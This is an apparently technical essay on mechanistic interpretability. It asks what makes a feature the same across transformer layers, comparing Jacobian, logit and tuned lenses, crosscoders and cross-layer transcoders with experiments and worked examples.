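For one of the measurements behind these boundaries, Gurnee and colleagues computed how similar the token directions at each layer are to one another, then compared these patterns between layers. Rotating all the directions at one layer together, which is a change of coordinates, would not affect the result. They found an early block, a long middle block and a short late block, with similar patterns inside each. Yet between 38 and 58, the average cosine between a token's Jacobian direction and its unembedding direction rose from near 0 to about 0.7.

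In the middle of the network, the token directions seem to turn relative to the unembedding while keeping much of their arrangement, as they would under a change of coordinates. The actual turn may be smaller than the measured one, because noise in J_l also lowers the cosine.

### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compiled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For one question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave uninterpretable fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The Jacobian lens recovered the hidden concepts best on all six sets. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost nothing on two sets.

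The lenses ranked in the opposite order on agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected from its training objective, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore better for forecasting the output early. But forecasting is a problem when identifying the same feature across layers, because "Mars" at layer 50 and "red" at the last layer are different features, and a map that turns one into the other has done some of the model's computation.

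The comparison also helps explain the logit lens's failures, which could come from turned directions or from a missing constant. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's token directions had a cosine of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant b_l, the two lenses gave almost the same predictions. The tuned lens's advantage at these depths therefore came from the constant, which carries no information about the text because it is the same for every input. If Gurnee and colleagues followed the original recipe, starting each translator at the identity may have helped keep A_l close to it. Still, better early predictions from a tuned lens are poor evidence that it has found a change of coordinates.

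### Swapping one concept for another

The lenses differ most usefully in what happens when someone edits the model along their directions. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the layer's directions for "spider" and "ant". Gurnee and colleagues compute the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, exchange the two entries to get c′, and set

h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

The edit does not change the part of h perpendicular to both directions. It is applied at every token position across a band of layers, using each layer's own pair of directions.

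Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8, but after the swap it answers 6. On 50 two-step prompts like this one, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the directions for intermediate concepts, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the directions for answers, such as "8". This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. It also counts against the possibility that the "spider" direction contains some "8", which would let the edit change the answer directly.

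A single direction can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The swap failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. Some failures may come from a basic limit of the method, which gives directions only to single-token concepts.

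In all three Claude models, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions changed answers more often than swaps along the logit lens's or the tuned lens's directions. This is the most direct evidence for translating directions. On the two-step prompts, erasing a Jacobian direction also disturbed the output about twice as much. If features kept the unembedding's directions in every layer, the logit lens should have done at least as well.

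Another experiment shows that the choice of direction matters. For each hidden concept, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split this difference into a part built from up to 25 token directions and a remainder. The first part usually held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values.

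Comparing two such differences of means across layers would therefore mostly mean comparing their remainders, which had little effect of their own on these answers. The comparison could show a large change in direction even if the part that the model uses for this task had barely moved.

### Replications

The failed replication on GPT-2 compared the lenses by how highly each ranked the model's own top next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed the small model's results. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the token's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer tested.

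This test measures agreement with the next token, on which the Jacobian lens also did badly in the original paper, so the results don't conflict. The experimenter's other test counts more against the lens. It compared how well the lenses predicted the tokens one to five places further on. The Jacobian lens's average over later positions should help with this, but it lost at every distance. Neither test measured whether the lenses can find hidden intermediate concepts, and the two models have only 124 million and 355 million parameters.

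The Jacobian lens has done better on larger models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a commentary Anthropic invited, he calls the comparison between lenses persuasive and says about 10 prompts seem to be enough to fit the lens. *The Jacobian lens*, an unsigned online tutorial, reports a rerun in which the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six of the original sets of prompts. On prompts containing typos, it scored 0.78 against the logit lens's 0.43, where 1 means the hidden concept always ranks first.

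I think the Jacobian lens finds directions that the logit lens misses, at least in fairly large models and when the target is an unspoken concept. It isn't necessarily the better lens for a small model or for predicting the next token.

### How much freedom the map may have

A claim that two directions match after translation is weaker when the translation has fewer limits, because a map with enough freedom can match any direction to any other. The table orders the possible maps for a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

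| Permitted map | Free numbers per pair of layers | What it must preserve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 0 | Every direction |
| Rotation | 8.4 million | Lengths, and the angles between features |
| Invertible linear | 16.8 million | Sums and multiples |
| Invertible affine | 16.8 million, plus 4,096 | Straight lines and parallels |
| Invertible nonlinear | No fixed limit | Only that different states stay different |

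Requiring the change of coordinates to be a rotation is a demanding standard, because a rotation preserves the cosine between every pair of features. If "French" and "formal" have a cosine of 0.3 at layer 10, the corresponding features at layer 20 must too.

A linear map is much more permissive. If each layer has 4,096 dimensions, some linear map will send any 4,096 linearly independent feature vectors at layer 10 exactly to any 4,096 at layer 20, even if the pairs are random and "French" is matched with "dog". So a perfect fit is evidence that the features match only when there are more pairs than dimensions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each layer has more features than dimensions, which provides the extra pairs. The proper test is then to fit the map on some features and check it on others.

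Nonlinear maps raise a different problem. The network's own layers between 40 and 80 form a nonlinear map that, given the states at other positions, takes each state at layer 40 exactly to the corresponding state at layer 80. This map also turns a state containing "spider" into one containing "eight". If we allowed it as a translation, we would have to count a feature as the same as anything the model computes from that feature.

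A map has to stay the same across inputs to count as a change of coordinates. If it can change with every input, even a linear map can send any non-zero state h to any target y, using the matrix yhᵀ/‖h‖². *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) gives a less trivial example. By altering how the gradients are computed, Golden obtained for each input a linear system that reproduces the model's output almost exactly, in models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. That system includes everything the model computed on the input, so it does more than change coordinates.

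Even a fixed map can add content if it is trained to match the final output, though it can't add information about the text that is missing from h_l. A translator can add associations, such as the link from Mars to red, and a constant that favours common words, and the tuned lens added both.

I would therefore try the identity first, then a rotation, and allow a general linear map only if it does clearly better on features not used to fit it. For an affine map, I would also report the constant's contribution separately. Although the Jacobian lens isn't a rotation, it has no constant and isn't trained to predict the output; its weak point is the averaging.

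### What an average Jacobian leaves out

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connected the average Jacobian to ordinary regression. If the later state y is a smooth function of h, and h follows a Gaussian distribution, then

E[∂y/∂h] = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of y from h. In that case, measuring the effect of small changes gives the same matrix as fitting a line to the data. Real activations aren't Gaussian and real layers aren't linear, so both assumptions introduce errors. In Qwen3-8B, these errors were larger in layers further from the output, which could explain why the early layers were unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the content was missing from those layers or the lens was failing.

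Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, doubt that the regression account applies, because a few activations in a transformer are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also point out that an average Jacobian needn't behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. For a unit direction v, they write the length of the averaged response as

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v).

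Here a(v) is the average size of the response in individual cases. The two other factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the responses agree across later positions and across contexts. Suppose a feature makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half. Then ρ_c(v) is 0 and the feature disappears from J_l, although the model uses it every time. The lens can translate features that have a consistent effect, but it may give no counterpart for one whose effect depends on context.

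One remedy is to average separately over groups of similar cases. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. This may recover some of what a single average cancels, but it gives the researcher more choices, so a match found this way needs a stricter test.

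Multiplying the average effects of successive stages also generally gives a different result from averaging over the whole path. Suppose a signal passes through two stages that both double it in half of all contexts and both reduce it to zero in the other half. The whole path multiplies the signal by (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on average, but each stage multiplies it by 1 on average, so the product of the two averages is 1. Similarly, the average Jacobian from layer 10 to layer 30 generally differs from the product of the averages for 10 to 20 and 20 to 30. A direction at layer 10 can therefore have two different translations at layer 30, one direct and one through layer 20. SAE Match had the same problem with chained matches.

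Making every comparison at the last layer removes this conflict. Let a be a direction at layer l and b a direction at layer m. They count as the same feature if J_l a and J_m b point in exactly the same direction. This relation is transitive, but it considers only effects on the output, so a feature that the model computes and then never uses has no translation. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the lens's token directions also lie in a small part of the space, so J_l maps many different early directions to nearly the same place.

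### The two-coordinate example

Suppose the layer in the original network adds 0.55 times the first coordinate to the second. Its Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0.55, 1), so it maps the early direction (1, 0) to the late direction (1, 0.55). On the change-of-coordinates view, these directions are one feature, even though they are 29 degrees apart.

In the variant, the extra 0.55 comes from an earlier sentence. Changing the first coordinate does not affect the 0.55, so the Jacobian at this position is the identity. It sends the old feature, (1, 0), to itself, so (1, 0.55) is not the feature's translation.

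Fitting a map to the states doesn't distinguish the networks, because both pass through the same states on ordinary inputs. Regression sends (1, 0) to (1, 0.55) and finds one feature in both networks. This doesn't contradict the result of Yan and colleagues, which requires the later state to depend only on h. In the variant, the later state also depends on the earlier sentence, which happens to vary with the first coordinate.

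Even in the original network, the answer depends on what we translate. If a later component reads along (1, 0.55), carrying that direction back through the layer gives (1.30, 0.55), which is 23 degrees from (1, 0). The token directions of the Jacobian lens are such reading directions, although Gurnee and colleagues also write along them when they steer or swap.

The Jacobian result also depends on the layer responding smoothly. Suppose the layer instead adds 0.55 whenever the first coordinate is above 0.5. When the coordinate is near 0 or 1, a small change in it doesn't affect the amount added, so the Jacobian is the identity and doesn't distinguish the original network from the variant. Only a change as large as setting the coordinate to 0 still distinguishes them.

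## The view that a feature is what fires on the same inputs

Another way to match features across layers is to compare the inputs on which they are active. Lindsey and colleagues contrast crosscoders, which use this approach, with the dictionary that Yun and colleagues fitted to all the layers of BERT. In that dictionary, a feature stays the same across layers if its direction does, whereas a crosscoder feature can change direction from layer to layer and still count as the same feature if it is active on the same inputs.

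This view fits how researchers name latents, since they read the texts on which each latent fires. If a latent at layer 10 and another at layer 20 both fire on drug dosages and nothing else, both will be named "drug dosages", whatever the angle between their directions. Firing patterns can also be compared without a common coordinate frame. In nostalgebraist's rotating version of GPT-2, every feature keeps its firing pattern, so researchers don't have to fit a map between layers or decide how flexible it may be. Exact agreement between firing patterns is also transitive, though approximate agreement brings back the problem with thresholds.

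One could apply the criterion to separate SAEs by grouping latents that fire together. Lindsey and colleagues think this would be difficult in practice, particularly because SAE training is partly random. A crosscoder does the grouping during training instead.

### One activation for all layers

A crosscoder reads a token's residual stream at every layer and adds up what the encoders find:

z = σ(Σ_l E_l h_l + b),

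where E_l is the encoder matrix for layer l and σ again sets negative values to zero. Each layer then has its own decoder matrix D_l:

ĥ_l = D_l z + c_l.

The vector z contains one number per latent, and all the layers share it. Latent i's direction at layer l is column i of D_l, written d_{l,i}. No constraint links d_{10,i} to d_{11,i}, so the vector's orientation and length can change with depth. The length of d_{l,i}, called the decoder norm, sets how strongly the latent contributes at that layer. If z_i is 3 and the decoder norms at layers 10 and 20 are 0.5 and 2, the latent contributes vectors of length 1.5 and 6. So for a single latent to capture a feature at both layers, the feature must have the same on/off pattern at each, and its strengths at the two layers must also keep a fixed ratio across inputs.

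Lindsey and colleagues call this version acausal, since a latent may read layer 15 and help rebuild layer 3. (They also tried causal variants, whose latents write only to the layer they read and later ones.) Training minimises

Σ_l ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + λ Σ_i z_i Σ_l ‖d_{l,i}‖.

The penalty multiplies each activation by the sum of the latent's decoder norms, which keeps the crosscoder's loss comparable with that of the SAEs. If a feature contributes a vector of length 1 at each of 18 layers, the penalty is 18λ whether 18 SAE latents represent it or one crosscoder latent does. With the more obvious choice, the length of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors, √(Σ_l ‖d_{l,i}‖²), the crosscoder latent's penalty would be only about 4.2λ, which would favor spreading a latent over many layers.

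The sum also allows a latent to drop a layer. For example, a latent might always have an activation of 1 and need to contribute vectors of length 1 at one layer and 0.1 at another. With λ = 0.4, the decoder norms that minimise the loss are 0.80 and 0 under the sum, but 0.80 and 0.08 under the joint length. The sum therefore produces latents specific to one layer, which Lindsey and colleagues wanted to be able to find. They note that if neither of these aims matters, the joint length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents.

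The drawback is that a zero can be wrong. In the example, the feature is actually present at the second layer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage. They found it in crosscoders trained on a base model and its chat-tuned version instead of on two layers, but the penalty has the same form. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on layers 12 and 16 of a Pythia model. With the weakest penalty tried, about 7% of latents belonged only to layer 12 and 21% only to layer 16, although thousands of latents were active at once in that run. No such latents appeared in runs with a joint penalty. The number of features that seem to exist at only one layer therefore depends on the penalty as well as the network.

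### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They normalised each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally, kept λ fixed, and searched for the best dictionary size at each training budget.

It isn't obvious how to compare crosscoders and SAEs fairly. A crosscoder with F latents has an encoder and a decoder at every layer, so training it takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with F latents each, or 18F latents in total. To outperform the SAEs with the same amount of computation, each crosscoder latent would have to replace many SAE latents.

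With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. It did worse for the same amount of computation, and at large budgets it needed about twice as much to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was that it needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model with the same reconstruction error. The SAEs need 18 active latents to describe a feature that is present at all 18 layers, while a crosscoder may need only one.

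These results show that a lot of activity is linearly correlated across layers. This is unsurprising in a residual stream, where addition alone carries earlier components forward. The results don't show that each group of correlated activations functions as one feature in the network.

The experiment also gave no sign that features typically last for a particular number of layers. Lindsey and colleagues restricted each latent to a window of K neighbouring layers and varied K from 1 (equivalent to separate SAEs) to 18 (all the layers). The loss changed roughly linearly with K. If most features lasted about five layers, we would expect little improvement from widening the window much beyond that.

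They call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting. They didn't systematically study how interpretable the latents were, but their impression was that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents.

### How latents spread and turn

In a random sample of 50 latents, most had decoder norms that peaked at one layer and declined on either side, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many kept a substantial norm across most or all of the layers.

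Such a curve may not show the history of a feature. The crosscoder is acausal, so a latent with a large norm at layer 3 may get its activation from evidence that first appears at layer 12. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found latents whose norms were spread evenly over eight layers but whose activations depended on about two. Normalising each layer also makes the decoder norm shrink for a component that later layers leave unchanged, because the residual stream grows around it.

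A shortage of latents can also favour wide ones. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why in the case of two models. A latent shared by both models incurs twice the penalty but removes twice the error, so a useful latent has about twice the net benefit if it is shared. When a dictionary of 1,024 latents had to cover 700 true features in their synthetic data, the latents exclusive to one model fired more often than the shared ones, probably because each had to cover several features to justify its penalty. The difference disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 features. The advantage of a wide latent could be much larger with 18 layers in place of two models.

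Lindsey and colleagues picked out three latents to show how directions change across layers. The first latent's direction changed over about as many layers as its norm took to fade. The second kept a fairly stable direction wherever its norm was appreciable. The third persisted through the whole model, but its direction changed rapidly. A random sample of 36 latents showed similar variety. Most directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they still drifted a good deal, even across layers where the norm stayed high.

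Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual connections don't just passively relay these features. As in the two-coordinate example, the old component may still remain unchanged, though this is less likely for the latent that kept turning rapidly.

### Do MLPs relay features along new axes?

In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a single MLP. Its encoders read only the residual stream just before the MLP, and its decoders were trained to reconstruct both that stream and the output the MLP adds to it.

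The latents formed three clusters by where their decoder norm lay. Some wrote only to the earlier stream, some only to the MLP's output, and some to both. Lindsey and colleagues interpret the output-only latents as newly computed features. One of these fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents that each fired on one such word in particular contexts.

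The latents that wrote to both places are more directly relevant to drift. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two decoder directions of latents with between 30% and 70% of their norm on the output side. The cosines were positive but low on average, and they varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features without nonlinear change but along a different axis, which would explain why directions change with depth.

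The original two-coordinate network does this if its layer is an MLP. The MLP reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 0.55). About 35% of the latent's norm is on the output side, the cosine between the two directions is 0, and their sum is 29 degrees from the input direction.

The three clusters are weaker evidence than they seem. Minder and colleagues found the same kind of three-way split between a base model and a chat model, and traced it to the penalty. Most of the latents that seemed specific to the chat model weren't. The low cosines are ambiguous, because an MLP that detects "the country is France" and writes "the capital is Paris" would also produce a latent with one firing pattern and two directions. The crosscoder can't distinguish between moving a feature to a new direction and computing a new property that always accompanies the old one.

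### Properties that always occur together

A weakness of this criterion is that it can't distinguish different features that fire on the same inputs. For example, a crosscoder might be trained on a collection in which every French text is a recipe and every recipe is in French. If the model represents "in French" at layer 5 and "a recipe" at layer 20, both features fire on the same texts. The crosscoder can cover both with one latent, which will appear to drift between the layers.

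Better data would separate the French direction from the recipe direction, because a French contract or an English recipe would activate only one of them. A defender of this view can therefore require that the two directions fire on the same inputs out of all possible inputs, rather than within one collection of text. This makes the claim much harder to establish, since no experiment can run every possible input.

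This view doesn't distinguish between properties that necessarily coincide. In ordinary decimal notation, a whole number is even exactly when its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. An early layer might represent whether the last digit is one of these, and a later layer might represent whether the number is divisible by two. No whole number would activate one without the other, yet only the first depends on how the number is written. The model might also use the two differently, for example the first to continue a pattern of digits and the second to halve a quantity. A strict defender of the view has to call them one feature, which I find hard to accept if later components read them separately.

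### A threshold that moves with depth

The opposite error is to split one concept into several features. In the earlier example, the model detects blunt complaints by layer 8 but ironic ones only at layer 20. The layer 20 direction fires on more inputs than the layer 8 direction, so this criterion counts them as two features, even though both represent "this sentence is a complaint".

A crosscoder could describe the model with one latent that fires on blunt complaints and writes to layers 8 and 20, and another that fires on ironic complaints and writes only to layer 20. It could also use one latent that fires on blunt complaints and writes only to layer 8, and another that fires on all complaints and writes only to layer 20. Both arrangements rebuild the states equally well, and if every decoder norm is 1, both have a sparsity penalty of 2λ for a blunt complaint and λ for an ironic one. Their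 losses are therefore equal, even though only the first arrangement contains a cross-layer feature.

Minder and colleagues analysed this problem for two models and call it latent decoupling. They recommend BatchTopK training, which drops the penalty and allows only a fixed average number of active latents. That favours the first arrangement, because a blunt complaint then needs one active latent instead of two. But the complaint concept still ends up as two latents.

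Mishra-Sharma and colleagues confirmed this behaviour on synthetic data from two artificial models. When they rotated the features that the models shared, the crosscoder still represented them with shared latents, but each latent's two directions had a lower cosine similarity. When they made a feature appear in the two models mostly on different inputs, the crosscoder represented it with exclusive latents, one for each model. Both results were as intended, although the features came from a common pool in both tests.

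This view and the fixed-direction view also give different results in real models. Minder and colleagues compared the latents that their penalised crosscoder assigned only to the base version of Gemma 2 2B with those it assigned only to the chat version. They found 109 pairs with cosines above 0.9, and in about 60% of them the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Each pair is one feature if features are defined by direction, but most pairs are two features if they are defined by the inputs they fire on. Minder and colleagues suggest that both models sometimes encode a concept in the same way but use it in different situations.

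A defender of the criterion could accept the split and say that "a complaint that layer 8 can recognise" is a different feature from "a complaint". But such splits would be too common, because any concept that a model recognises more reliably with depth would become a series of features, each firing on slightly more inputs than the last.

### Cross-layer superposition

Crosscoders were motivated by cross-layer superposition as well as by features that persist across layers. In cross-layer superposition, several layers write a feature together, and many features share the neurons of those layers rather than the neurons of just one layer, as in ordinary superposition.

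This sounds odd for layers that run one after another, but the residual stream makes it possible. Over two layers,

h_{l+2} = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_{l+1}(h_l + F_l(h_l)).

If the second layer responds little to what the first adds, the last term is close to F_{l+1}(h_l). The two layers then act almost like parallel halves of one wider layer. Lindsey and colleagues think this may be common when a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

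For example, one layer might write (0.5, 0.3) and the next (0.5, −0.3). The sum, (1, 0), points along the feature's direction, but neither vector does on its own. An SAE trained between the two layers would receive only the first vector, including the 0.3 component that the second layer cancels. Dictionary learning applied to both layers together is more likely to find the whole feature.

Small networks do learn computations of this kind. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a network trained to compute a function of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs. The computation for a single input used neurons in both MLPs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) extends this to 102 inputs and 51 neurons across three MLPs. However, these networks had too few neurons to give each function its own, and they show only that training can spread a computation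 across MLPs.

In language models, many crosscoder latents build up gradually, which suggests that several layers may form a feature together. Lindsey and colleagues caution that a latent whose norm rises from layer 5 to layer 9 may stand for a feature that five layers write jointly, or for one that layer 5 writes in full and later layers amplify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also distinguish a feature that persists from one that several layers form together.

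Averaging over inputs can also explain a gradual rise in decoder norm. Suppose the model has detected a concept in half of the relevant inputs by layer 5, always at full strength, and in the rest by layer 9. If a single latent covers all of these inputs with an activation of 1, its best decoder norm (ignoring the penalty) is 0.5 at layer 5 and 1 at layer 9. The norm rises gradually even though a single layer wrote the entire feature on each input.

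To tell whether layers write a feature in parallel or amplify what an earlier layer wrote, we have to look at individual inputs and intervene on the network. If we block layer 5's write on an input where the feature normally builds up, parallel layers will still write their shares, but amplifying layers will have nothing to amplify. Lindsey and colleagues say that confident interpretation would ideally need this kind of circuit analysis. It is also unclear how much capacity a network could gain from cross-layer superposition. The known limits on how many features fit into a space apply to a single layer's representation, and Shi and colleagues found no published limit for features spread over several layers.

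### The two-coordinate example

In the original network, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.55) fire on the same inputs, so by this criterion they are one feature that has turned by 29 degrees.

A crosscoder would also represent this as one feature. One latent with decoder vectors (1, 0) at the earlier layer and (1, 0.55) at the later layer has a penalty of (1 + 1.14)λ, or 2.14λ. The fixed-direction description requires a latent along (1, 0) at both layers and another along (0, 0.55) at the later layer, for a total penalty of 2.55λ with the same reconstruction. The penalty therefore favours merging the old component with the new one.

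The answer is the same for the variant, because its states are the same on ordinary inputs. It is also the same for a layer that adds 0.55 only when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5, as long as that coordinate is always 0 or 1.

To distinguish the variant from the original, we need inputs on which the variant's two sources differ. If the earlier sentence sometimes supplies evidence while the first coordinate is 0, the later state is (0, 0.55), so the second coordinate is active when the first is not. Strictly, the coordinates then carry two features. But a crosscoder could keep the merged latent for the common case, where it gives a lower training loss, and add a second latent for the exceptions. Its dictionary would then contain a drifting feature and a late one, even though the variant's layer never uses the first coordinate to produce the second.

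## The view that a feature is one computation with lasting effects

On ordinary inputs, the original two-coordinate network and its variant pass through the same states, but the later state has different causes in each. A fourth way of identifying features relies on these causes. On this view, a feature is one computation, such as an MLP in layer 8 detecting that a text is in French. A signal at layer 20 belongs to the same feature if that computation caused it, whatever its direction. If an MLP in layer 15 independently detects French from other words, that is a second feature, even if it writes along the same direction.

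Much of this view's appeal is that it simplifies circuit diagrams. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, where MLPs combine two features into a third, separate SAEs give 13 nodes and an ideal cross-layer dictionary gives three. The larger diagram has 14 arrows, of which 10 run from a feature to itself one layer later and only 4 show the first two features producing the third. The smaller diagram has two arrows. Someone who wants to know why the third feature is active loses little without the extra arrows, since most of them only show that a feature was already there. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes the same case, arguing that dictionaries that cover one layer each tend to learn a single computation repeatedly, as several disconnected nodes.

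Identifying a feature by the computation that produces it also avoids two problems of the other views. It separates the French and recipe features from the earlier example, which fire on the same texts but come from different computations. And it needs no similarity threshold. Two signals are the same feature if they come from the same computation, so sameness is transitive.

This view needs a rule for which effects continue a feature and which start a new one, because nearly everything in a network's later layers is an effect of something in earlier layers. For example, a representation of "Mars" helps cause a representation of "red", but hardly anyone would call those one feature.

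### Relay, amplification and recomputation

A feature from layer 8 may still be present at layer 20 because the residual stream carries it forward by default and no layer in between has changed it. This is passive relay. In amplification, later layers read the feature and write more of it. In recomputation, a later layer computes the same property from other information and would have done so without the early signal. The feature's presence at layer 20 is an effect of the first computation only in passive relay and amplification.

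Amplification may be common because the stream grows. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the stream's length increases exponentially with depth in several model families, and reports the same for the paper's own 18-layer model. Since each component normalises the stream before reading it, a vector of constant length has less and less influence as the stream grows. Suppose the stream grows by 5% per layer. After 20 layers it is 2.65 times as long, and a feature that has kept its share of the stream must have grown as much. Later layers then wrote 62% of the feature's final vector, though a single event may have started the process.

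The two-coordinate example shows which interventions distinguish these cases. The table also includes a network whose layer does nothing and a network whose layer acts as a backup, adding (0, 0.55) only if the first coordinate is missing.

| Network | Normal later state | First coordinate set to 0 before the layer | Layer's write blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relay only | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
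| Original: layer uses the first coordinate | (1, 0.55) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Variant: layer uses an earlier sentence | (1, 0.55) | (0, 0.55) | (1, 0) |
| Backup | (1, 0) | (0, 0.55) | (1, 0) |

Removing the early component distinguishes the original from the variant. A later component that reads along (1, 0.55) normally gets 1.14 in both. After the removal, it gets 0 in the original and 0.27 in the variant, where recomputation supplies the remaining 23% of the reading. In a mixed network whose layer takes half of its 0.55 from each source, 12% remains.

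Removing the early component doesn't distinguish relay from later writing that depends on the early signal, since the first two rows both end at (0, 0). To tell them apart, we have to leave the early component alone and see what the layer adds. This check also identifies the backup, which looks like recomputation after the removal even though the layer adds nothing on a normal run. Ameisen and colleagues mention this kind of self-correction as one reason an intervention might disagree with their diagrams.

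### From causal crosscoders to cross-layer transcoders

An acausal crosscoder can't separate a cause from its later effects, so Lindsey and colleagues also tried "weakly causal" crosscoders, in which each latent reads one layer and helps to rebuild that layer and all later ones. With the same training compute, weakly causal crosscoders did slightly worse than separate SAEs and slightly better than acausal crosscoders. They also make it possible to "hop back" in a diagram. If a latent at layer 10 depends on what a layer 1 latent contributes to layer 10, the arrow between them can start at layer 1 and skip the copies in between.

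A weakly causal crosscoder rebuilds the whole stream, so it mixes what a layer adds with what the layer received. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), on which Ameisen and colleagues based their circuit diagrams, predicts only what the MLPs add. Let x_s be the stream that the MLP in layer s reads, and m_l the output of the MLP in layer l. Each latent belongs to one layer and reads only there:

z_s = σ(E_s x_s),

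where σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The latent then has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. The reconstruction for layer l adds up the contributions of all latents at or before l:

m̂_l = Σ_{s≤l} D_{s→l} z_s.

Training minimises

Σ_l ‖m_l − m̂_l‖² + λ Σ_s Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_{s,i}‖ z_{s,i}),

where d_{s,i} joins all the decoder vectors of latent i into one long vector, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active latents.

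A cross-layer transcoder doesn't need later decoder vectors to preserve what a latent writes at an early layer, because the residual stream already carries it forward. These vectors describe what later MLPs add when the latent is active. This addition may be amplification, recomputation or a new property that follows from the old one, and the equations don't distinguish between these. Ameisen and colleagues found that some latents write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between.

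They then built a replacement model, which runs like the original except that the CLT's reconstructions replace the MLP outputs. With 10 million latents, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors accumulate because each layer receives slightly wrong states from the ones before it.

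The local replacement model, which is used to explain a single prompt, takes its attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and position, it also adds an error term, which is the true MLP output minus the reconstruction. Its activations and output therefore match the original model's exactly. Shi and colleagues point out that the error terms contain whatever the transcoders miss, so this match is not evidence that the latents are right.

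With attention and normalisation fixed, the latents' thresholds are the only nonlinearity left. The direct effect of latent a at layer s on the input of latent b at layer t is a single number:

A_{a→b} = z_a Σ_{s≤l<t} d_{a,l}ᵀ J_{l→t} e_b.

Here d_{a,l} is what latent a writes to layer l, J_{l→t} carries that vector to layer t through the residual connections and the fixed attention heads, and e_b holds the encoder weights of latent b. Each arrow in the diagram is one such sum, which combines everything latent a writes at every layer before t, so it doesn't show how much came from the first write and how much from MLPs further up. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the diagram also can't show why a head moved information from one position to another.

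### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder reads the stream in the same way but writes only to its own layer's MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues trained both kinds on their 18-layer model. With the same number of latents, the CLTs did better on reconstruction, sparsity, interpretability and matching the model's next-token predictions. But CLTs have many more decoder weights, and with equal training compute they were better on some measures and comparable on others.

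The diagrams differed more. The table gives the numbers that Ameisen and colleagues list beside pairs of example graphs, all from dictionaries with 10 million latents. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error term. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on important nodes.

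| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average path length, input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

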